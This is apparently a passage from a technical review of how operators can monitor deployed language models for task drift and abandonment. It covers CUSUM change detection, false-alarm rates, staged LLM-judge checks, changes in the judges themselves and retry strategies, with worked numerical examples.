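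Most of these failures are not abandonment, since a reply with four bullet points can still answer the question. *IHBench* (2026), which measures task fulfilment more directly, found that in 24 of 26 voice model configurations, the model became less likely to fulfil the user's task as the conversation got longer.

Asking a model to state its task is a poor way to check for drift. In 88.6% of the failures that Zhu and Yuan recorded, the model could still state the rule it had just broken. Models also broke rules they could state in the longer tests, which ran up to 50 turns. Menon and colleagues also saw models identify the right goal but fail to pursue it. Arike and colleagues found that stated goals did match the amount of drift in the older models they tested, so this check may have become less useful.

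### A fall in accuracy that quality scores missed

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tests whether a drop in the coherence or consistency of a model's replies can warn that its accuracy will fall during a conversation. Falling accuracy is different from abandonment, but the study is one of the most direct tests of monitoring over a long conversation.

The first experiment used 48 maths problems, each revealed over four to nine turns. The model saw all the user's messages, either with or without its own earlier replies. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96% to 85%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information after it had everything it needed. That is closer to abandonment than a wrong answer is, because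 the model never attempted the final question.

The second experiment used 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. Each turn changed something, such as the number of crates in a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. In a comparison version, a program replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. The table shows the share of correct answers.

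| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, turns 1–5 | 61% | 60% | 61% |
| Full history, turns 6–20 | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| Full history, turns 21–100 | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| Correct summary, turns 21–100 | 65% | 69% | 71% |

Harder questions don't explain the fall. In conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary. The summary shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier mistakes and supplied the correct state, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most.

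Şenol then looked at three scores that an operator could calculate without knowing the right answer. The next table compares them with accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data for all three.

| Score | What it measures | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is right | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
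| Coherence | Whether neighbouring steps of the reasoning avoid contradiction | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | Whether repeated attempts have similar wording | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose as accuracy fell sharply, and coherence fell only slightly. In a replay of the first experiment's data, both stability and coherence rose for GPT-4o-mini. A model that has the wrong number of crates in its history can reason sensibly from that number and reach the same wrong answer every time, so an alarm for incoherent or unstable replies would not go off.

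No candidate signal passed any of three tests. The first test was whether a signal could warn of the early collapse. None could, because accuracy began to fall immediately, before a detector could establish a baseline.

The second test was whether a monitor could detect a planned increase in difficulty within 33 turns, without raising false alarms in conversations where difficulty stayed the same. Şenol used the version with correct summaries, which avoids the early collapse. A rule based on coherence caught 11 of 18 increases for Llama-3 and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations, respectively.

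The third test was whether the coherence detector would raise an alarm before a detector that had access to accuracy, and whether this would hold across models. In a later analysis of the conversations where both detectors raised an alarm, the coherence detector was first in three of five with GPT-4o-mini, neither of the two with Llama-3, and one of seven with Gemma.

These results don't show that abandonment would be equally hard to detect. In the long conversations, a wrong answer was still an attempt at the task, whereas a refusal or a change of subject might alter the scores much more. The models are also old or small, and Şenol did not test token entropy or comparisons with a fresh copy of the model. But the study gives a good reason not to treat coherent replies as evidence that a model is still doing the task.

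### Comparing messages with examples

Embeddings allow a more direct comparison with the assigned work. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source tool for coding agents that compares each user message with examples of good and bad working habits. For example, checking that a website works after an update is a good habit, and assuming that it works is a bad one. The tool needs no access to the agent's internals.

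It embeds the message, finds the three most similar examples of each kind, and averages their cosines, giving some examples more weight than others:

Drift score = average cosine with good examples − average cosine with bad examples

Despite its name, a high drift score means that the message looks on-task. The tool sorts messages into three bands:

| Band | Rule |
|---|---|
| Aligned | Score above 0.05 |
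| Neutral | No other band applies |
| Deviation | Score below −0.032, or a cosine of at least 0.538 with any one bad example |

Suppose the three highest cosines are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42 for the good examples and 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49 for the bad ones. With equal weights, the averages are 0.46 and 0.51, so the score is −0.05 and the tool raises an alert.

The tool scores only the user's messages, so the score won't change if the model ignores a sensible request. It also scores each message separately, so it doesn't add up small changes over a session. An operator could apply the same calculation to the model's replies and track the results over time, but Wang's tests don't show how well that would work.

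Wang set the thresholds on 100 synthetic messages, 50 good and 50 bad. That is enough to show some useful signal in the examples, but too few to establish a false-positive rate. Even if a detector flagged none of the 50 good messages, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 5.8% (95% upper confidence limit). If it caught 42 of the 50 bad ones, its true recall could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The sample is therefore too small to justify a threshold as precise as −0.032.

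The choice of messages is a bigger problem than their number, because the test set was written by hand to cover typical good and bad requests. Wang also took the messages that the tool got wrong and added ten reworded versions to the bad examples. This raised the AUC on the same 100 messages from 0.84 to 0.92, so the higher figure is not a fair estimate for new messages. The paper's abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on messages from real sessions, but the section on that test has only a note that results will follow.

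### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A threshold applied to each score separately can miss a small but lasting change. Change-point detection looks for the moment when the pattern in a series of scores changes. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should use this method on deployed models, with scores for properties such as reliability or refusal behaviour.

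The best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which dates from 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the suspicion score at turn t, scaled so that normal turns have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. S starts at zero, and the monitor subtracts the offset κ at every turn. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

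In the following example, κ is 0.5 and the model begins to drift at turn 5.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (z) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Total (S) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at turn 9. A rule that flags single scores above 2 would never raise one.

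The offset makes normal scores average below zero, so the total is less likely to cross the threshold by chance. A long normal period would then push the total far below zero if it were never reset to zero, and drift would have to make up that ground before it could raise an alarm. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains both points for radio signals.

CUSUM can also use yes-or-no verdicts. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the ideal score as the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's probability after a change to its probability before. Suppose an LLM judge labels 5% of normal turns and 40% of drifted turns as off-task. An "off-task" verdict then adds log(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, and an "on-task" verdict adds log(0.60/0.95), or −0.46. These scores need no offset because they already average below zero on normal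 turns. With a threshold of 4, two "off-task" verdicts in a row would raise an alarm, but a single one would not.

### Delay and false alarms

A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. In the example, a threshold of 2 would raise the alarm at turn 8 instead of turn 9, but a threshold of 0.3 would raise a false alarm at turn 3. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average amount added per turn, so it also depends on the size of the change. If drifted scores average 1.2, each turn adds 0.7 and the total takes four or five turns to reach a threshold of 3. If they average 0.7, it takes about 15 turns. If they average less than 0.5, the total tends to return to zero and reaches the threshold only by chance.

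*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two sides of this trade-off as the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the average delay in detecting a real change. The paper's method, which is related to CUSUM, controlled false alarms with as few as 30 calibration examples. Those examples have to come from the same kind of data as the stream before any change, and Wang's synthetic messages may not meet that condition.

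*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to real agent runs. A small network trained on healthy runs predicted the next step's text embedding, token uncertainty and action data, and CUSUM added up the prediction errors. When drift is slow, each step can still be predictable from the last, so the individual errors may be small. The monitor caught 66% to 86% of deliberately introduced goal drift in four of the five datasets that contained it.

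The monitor didn't transfer well to another model. After calibration on Qwen2.5-7B, it had an AUC of 53% on Llama-3.1-8B and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama raised the AUC to 89%. The monitor also needs time to gather evidence. In an outside collection of failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, and the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures.

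### What the scores need to measure

CUSUM only adds up the scores, so it misses anything they don't detect. In one of Dubey's runs, an agent invented a figure and the running total stayed flat, because nothing else about its behaviour had changed. Coherence scores would have the same weakness in the conversation about the sofa, where every reply was coherent.

The scores should compare each step with the assigned task. For a chatbot told to reply in French, a language identifier's confidence that each reply is in French is a direct measure. For the support request, an LLM judge could check at each turn whether the refund is still outstanding and whether the reply helps to resolve it. This would also catch inaction, which comparing neighbouring replies would miss.

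The monitor also has to update its record of the task when the user changes the request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compares conversations of equal length in which the user either stated a fixed request at the start or changed it along the way. Models scored 0.734 with the fixed request and 0.469 with the changing one. A monitor is therefore most needed when the request changes, but if it still compared replies with the first request, it would flag a model for correctly following the latest one.

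A monitor can also miss drift that comes and goes. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent may return to the task for a while after first drifting. If the suspicion scores alternate between 1.5 and −0.5, a CUSUM with an offset of 0.5 alternates between 1 and 0 and never reaches a threshold of 3. A separate count of off-task steps would catch this pattern.

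Even a good score may not reveal a small change within one conversation. Şenol calculated the smallest fall in accuracy that a simple threshold can reliably detect:

Smallest fall = (1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √(mW)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of single right-or-wrong results before and after the fall, W is the number of recent turns in the average, and m is the number of conversations combined. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single check and an 80% chance of detection. If accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20, the smallest detectable fall is about 24 percentage points for one conversation and 10 for six. Repeated checks make detection harder. In simulations of the actual detectors, one conversation was enough to detect only falls of about 50 points.

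If a model abandons its task completely, any good measure of whether it is doing the task should fall by that much, so one conversation may be enough to detect it. To detect smaller changes, an operator can combine scores from many conversations. The combined scores could show that a model update has made drift more common, but they would not identify the individual conversations affected, such as those where a customer is still waiting for a refund.

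## How many false alarms would a live monitor raise, and what should follow an alarm?

Most alarms from a simple monitor would probably be false, because models rarely abandon ordinary tasks. Checking outputs in stages can greatly reduce false alarms and cost, but it works best when the stages make different mistakes. An operator can accept more false alarms if each one only prompts the model to try again, because that costs far less than paying someone to read its output.

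### Why rare failures bring so many false alarms

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and the model abandons one task in 1,000. A monitor with 90% recall catches 900 of the 1,000 failures. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable outputs, so only about 8% of its alarms are for abandoned tasks. The table shows how that share changes with the false-positive rate. All these figures are illustrative.

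| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.09% | 900 | 899 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The general rule is

True alarms / false alarms = (recall / false-positive rate) × (failures / acceptable outputs)

In the top row, this gives 90 × 1/999, or about one true alarm for every 11 false ones. Perfect recall would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8% to 9%, so an operator who wants fewer wasted reviews should focus on lowering the false-positive rate.

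Test results can hide this problem because test sets contain so many failures. The two RWS detectors had a combined precision of 77% on data in which a fifth of the segments were overgenerations, but their precision would be about 1% here. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes the same calculation for tools that verify citations, and estimates that if 2% of citations are faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags will be right. A benchmark can still show which detector is better, but not whether it is good enough to deploy.

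*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and that a second judge did not confirm 94% of them. For most types of failure, the team then had the judge read each output several times, up to five, and raise an alarm only if every reading found a failure. The team also chose the best-suited judge model for each type of failure and gave most of the judges new instructions that reserve a "fail" for clear or pervasive problems.

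On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The share of cases flagged for unjustified refusals fell from 10.8% to 0.2%. The team tuned the judges on these cases, so precision may be lower on live traffic.

A general judge of task adherence remained too noisy to deploy. Its best version flagged 8.3% of the cases, because it had to check each output against long and varied instructions. Rohlfs and colleagues recommend building a separate judge for each of the most important instructions. The furniture shop, for example, could have a judge that checks only whether the reply deals with the customer's billing problem.

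### Checking outputs in stages

A staged monitor runs checks that need little compute on every output and saves the compute-heavy ones for outputs that still look suspicious. The following example uses the same million requests, with made-up but plausible error rates.

- Simple rules look for blank output, the wrong language, an implausible length and broken formatting. They raise an alarm only in clear cases, such as a long English reply to a request for Spanish. They catch 400 of the 1,000 failures and wrongly flag 0.01% of the acceptable outputs.
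- A similarity or QE score picks out 90% of the remaining failures, along with 5% of the acceptable outputs.
- An LLM judge reads only the outputs that the score picked out. It has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Outputs checked | Failures picked out | Acceptable outputs picked out | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,000,000 | 400 | 100 | none yet |
| Similarity or QE score | 999,500 | 540 | 49,945 | 60 |
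| LLM judge | 50,485 | 486 | 499 | 54 |
| Final alarms | – | 886 | 599 | 114 |

About 60% of the final alarms are correct. If the same judge read every output, it would miss 100 failures instead of 114 but raise 9,990 false alarms instead of 599.

Staging also saves most of the cost. If a judge call costs 1 unit, a similarity score 0.01 and the rules 0.0001, the staged monitor costs about 60,600 units a day, compared with a million for the judge alone. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a test for whether an early stage is worth having:

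Share of cases the stage settles > cost of the stage / cost of the next stage

The similarity score settles 95% of the outputs it receives, at 1% of the cost of a judge call per output, so running it first saves most of the cost of judging every output. If traffic changes and 10% of outputs go on to the judge instead of 5%, spending on the judge doubles. An operator should track the share of outputs that each stage passes on.

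A similar design has worked for judging the quality of model responses. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a fast model scored every response and sent only the uncertain cases to an LLM judge. This cut costs by 70% to 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

### When the stages make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the judge is no more likely to be wrong about the outputs it receives than about any others. That is optimistic, because the similarity score selects unusual outputs. Both stages could wrongly flag a translation that expands an abbreviation, or a correct but very short reply. If half of the judge's 9,990 potential false alarms are among the outputs it receives, the staged monitor raises about 5,100 false alarms and 15% of its alarms are right. If all of them are, the share falls to 8%, and the similarity score saves money but does not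 improve precision.

Automatic judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which Jev, a fast first-stage model, was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels may be mistaken, but the result suggests that a larger judge would correct few of these errors, even if it received these cases.

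Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

Effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of just 0.2 makes ten judges equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten open models was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about two.

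Repeated readings by one judge, as at MagicSchool, have the same limit. If a judge wrongly fails an acceptable output 10% of the time and its errors are random, the chance of five wrong verdicts in a row is 0.001%. But a judge that misinterprets its instructions may give the same wrong verdict all five times. Requiring unanimity also lowers recall somewhat, since a judge that catches a failure 98% of the time will catch it five times in a row only 90% of the time, assuming its misses are independent.

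Missed failures need separate attention because later stages can't catch an output that an earlier stage has let through. "La capital de Francia es París" passes a language check and may get a fairly high similarity score, so it might never reach the judge. Adding a check that makes different mistakes would help more here than improving an existing one. For example, a rule could flag outputs that lack a question mark when the source has one, much as Sun and Miceli-Barone did, and it would take almost no compute.

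### Setting thresholds with few human labels

An operator can limit the false-positive rate without labels, because almost all live outputs are acceptable. If a threshold flags 0.1% of a normal day's traffic, its false-positive rate can't be meaningfully higher than 0.1%. People need to label only a sample of the alarms to estimate precision. If 90 of 200 labelled alarms are right, precision is 45%, give or take about seven percentage points.

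Recall is much harder to measure. In the staged example, only about one in 8,800 unflagged outputs is a failure. A reviewer who reads 500 of them will almost certainly find none, but that result is also consistent with nearly 6,000 missed failures a day.

One solution is to collect clear examples of abandonment and check that the monitor still catches them. MagicSchool has 12 to 79 such examples for each judge, and its judges catch them all. However, the true recall for such clear failures could still be as low as 73.5% for a judge tested on 12 examples, or 95.4% for one tested on 79 (95% confidence limits). Recall for subtler failures could be lower.

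Another solution is to sample more heavily where failures are more likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest favours content with high risk scores in its daily sample, so the sample contains more violations. To keep the estimate representative of all views, it gives those items less weight, so an item that was 20 times as likely to be sampled counts one-twentieth as much.

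Checking some unflagged output is worthwhile even if it finds little. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning no monitor had flagged them. Public incidents are probably not typical, since a failure that a monitor catches early is less likely to become public.

The share of outputs that a monitor flags can also be a poor guide to how often the model fails. A standard correction is

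Estimated failure rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the first example, the monitor flags 1.089% of outputs, and the formula correctly gives a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the false-positive rate is really 0.9% and the operator still assumes 1%, the formula gives a negative failure rate. The correction therefore helps little unless the false-positive rate is very small or the operator knows it very precisely.

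Prediction-powered risk monitoring instead corrects the judge with a steady supply of new human labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the failure rate at each step as

R = η × J(unlabelled) + H(labelled) − η × J(labelled)

J is the failure rate according to an automatic judge, H is the rate according to people, and η controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose η is 1 and the judge finds failures in 3.0% of a large unlabelled sample. On a smaller labelled sample, the judge finds failures in 2.8% of cases and people find them in 1.0%. The judge's rate is 1.8 percentage points too high on that sample, so the estimate is 3.0 + 1.0 − 2.8 = 1.2%.

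The monitor averages these estimates over time and allows for sampling error. It raises an alarm when

Lower bound on the average rate > upper bound on the normal rate + tolerance

If the normal rate is at most 1.5% and the operator tolerates a rise of one percentage point, the alarm sounds once the lower bound exceeds 2.5%. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however poor the judge is, and most of the experiments set this limit at 25%. The method requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the traffic.

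In a test on a small question-answering model, people labelled one answer per step and a language model judged 15 more. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average failure rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the human labels. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450.

The method is slow partly because it averages over the whole history. If a model fails 1% of the time for 100 days and then 11% of the time, the average takes 12 days to pass 2%. CUSUM largely avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero. Rare failures are also a problem. With one label per step and a failure rate of 0.1%, people would see about one failure in 1,000 steps. Prediction-powered monitoring is therefore better at detecting a large rise in abandonment than a small one, and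 it does not identify which outputs failed.

A threshold should also keep working when conditions change slightly. For this reason, when Garland and Berger designed Pterodactyl, their entry to WMT26, they preferred good results across a broad range of thresholds to a higher score at a single threshold. Suppose one judge has an MCC of about 0.50 at every threshold from 70 to 90, while another reaches 0.56 at 80 but only 0.30 at 75 and 85. The first is safer if the ratings may shift by a few points. A live monitor's ratings can shift in this way when an operator hires new reviewers or rewrites their guidelines.

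However, a stable MCC doesn't guarantee a stable number of alarms. On a test set in which half the outputs are failures, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% at 90% recall lowers MCC only from 0.90 to 0.89. In the service with a million requests, the same change adds about 9,000 false alarms a day. An operator should also compare thresholds by how many alarms each would raise on live traffic.

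### When the judge changes

An LLM judge can change while the model it monitors stays the same. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to investigate to find out that the products had not become worse.

The operator's own edits can do similar damage. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors product recommendations and search results at a large US retailer. The team changed the judge's response format and scoring instructions but kept the descriptions of what makes a good recommendation. The table shows AUC on about 420 human-labelled recommendations.

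| Judge | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.1% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 52.8% |

The team had written the new prompt for o3, and it left GPT-5 barely better than guessing. Even with o3, results were mixed. Precision rose from 67% to 76% for related products, but recall fell from 63% to 32% for substitute products. The team deployed the new prompt anyway because it gave fewer false alarms on the most common task and produced replies that software could read more reliably. Newer judges may be less sensitive to prompt changes, but an operator should retest the judge after any change, including one that seems to affect only formatting.

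MOSS compares each run with the previous seven days and warns if the average score falls by 1.5 points out of 10 or the alarm rate rises by 15 percentage points. It also compares the last week with the last month to catch slow changes. These limits would be far too loose for rare failures. The staged monitor flags about 0.15% of outputs, and a tenfold rise in abandonment would lift that to only about 0.9%, so an operator should look at the relative change instead.

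When live alarms increase, having the judge rescore a fixed set of outputs can help show why. If its verdicts differ from the earlier ones, the judge has probably changed. If they are the same, the cause is more likely to be the monitored model or its traffic. After a sudden rise, Pinterest similarly has the judge relabel the same sample and sends the most influential cases to experts.

### Trying again, changing the model or asking a person

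Operators have automated detection much more than the response to an alarm. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Software usually detects problems and sends alerts, while people do much of the work of choosing thresholds and investigating causes. For generative AI, the main automatic response is to block or mask the output. Evidence that these methods work is thin. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine had tested it in live production.

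The simplest response to abandonment is to generate the output again. In the study that produced the 3,415 labelled translations, Guerreiro and colleagues tested a repair method called DeHallucinator, which flags suspicious translations with Seq-Logprob, generates ten new versions of each with dropout on, and keeps the version that COMET-QE scores highest. On 200 flagged translations, the share that were correct rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations became about a third as common.

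Nearly all translations that were already correct stayed correct, so false alarms did little harm. Although COMET-QE had been one of the worst detectors, it was better than Seq-Logprob at choosing the new version. A quality metric is probably better suited to choosing the best of ten versions than to recognising a terrible translation.

These results come from an NMT model, and fully detached hallucinations, the kind closest to abandonment, were the hardest to repair. For a language model, the benefit of trying again depends on why it failed. Four more attempts will all fail only 6% of the time if the model fails on an input half the time, but 81% of the time if it fails on that input 95% of the time. Many of ChatGPT's failures in 2023 were like the first case, while refusals to translate languages the model barely knows are probably closer to the second.

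Refusals need a separate rule. If a monitor treats every refusal as abandonment and retries until the model complies, it gives a harmful request several chances to succeed. Before retrying, an operator should check whether the refusal follows the service's own policy.

When trying again doesn't help, the operator can switch to another model. Translation companies already do something similar. According to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), deployed systems often use a QE score to decide whether to accept a translation or send it to a more capable model for correction. *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025) calculates the largest share of translations that can go to a larger model before the arrangement costs more than using that model for everything:

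Largest share = 1 − (size of small model + size of QE model) / size of large model

If the large model is ten times the size of the small one and the QE model is tiny, the limit is about 90% of outputs. The staged monitor would send only 0.15% to the large model, which would add very little computation. The new output still needs the same checks, because another model may replace an obvious refusal with fluent but made-up text, as some did with Dinka and Kanuri.

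False alarms waste staff time when people have to review them. At one minute per alarm, the 10,890 alarms from the single-stage monitor would occupy about 23 people for eight hours a day, and the 1,485 from the staged monitor would occupy about three. Automatic retries would shorten the review queue but could raise the share of false alarms in it. If retries fix two thirds of the real failures, about 300 remain, but many of the 599 false alarms may recur because the same inputs trigger them again. Only a third of the cases reviewers see could then be real.

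Reviewers also need to know what counts as a useful alarm. Experts at the retailer judged 98 of 116 alarms worth acting on, although only 65 met the strict definition of a bad recommendation.

A monitor that finishes before the user sees the reply can hold the reply back, but one that runs afterwards can only prompt a correction. If the model can issue refunds, a retry could issue the same refund twice, so the operator should check the action log before allowing one. If no response works in time, the service should tell the user that it hasn't completed the task.

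Alarms are also useful as a group, because many may have the same cause. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, the challenge that sources reported most often was tracing a problem to the part of the system responsible. At the retailer, a cluster of alarms about children's books revealed a faulty source of extra recommendations, which had suggested an adult horror novel. Nesen and colleagues found that 41.6% of recommendations raised an alarm in the old system, compared with 9.8% in a corrected one.
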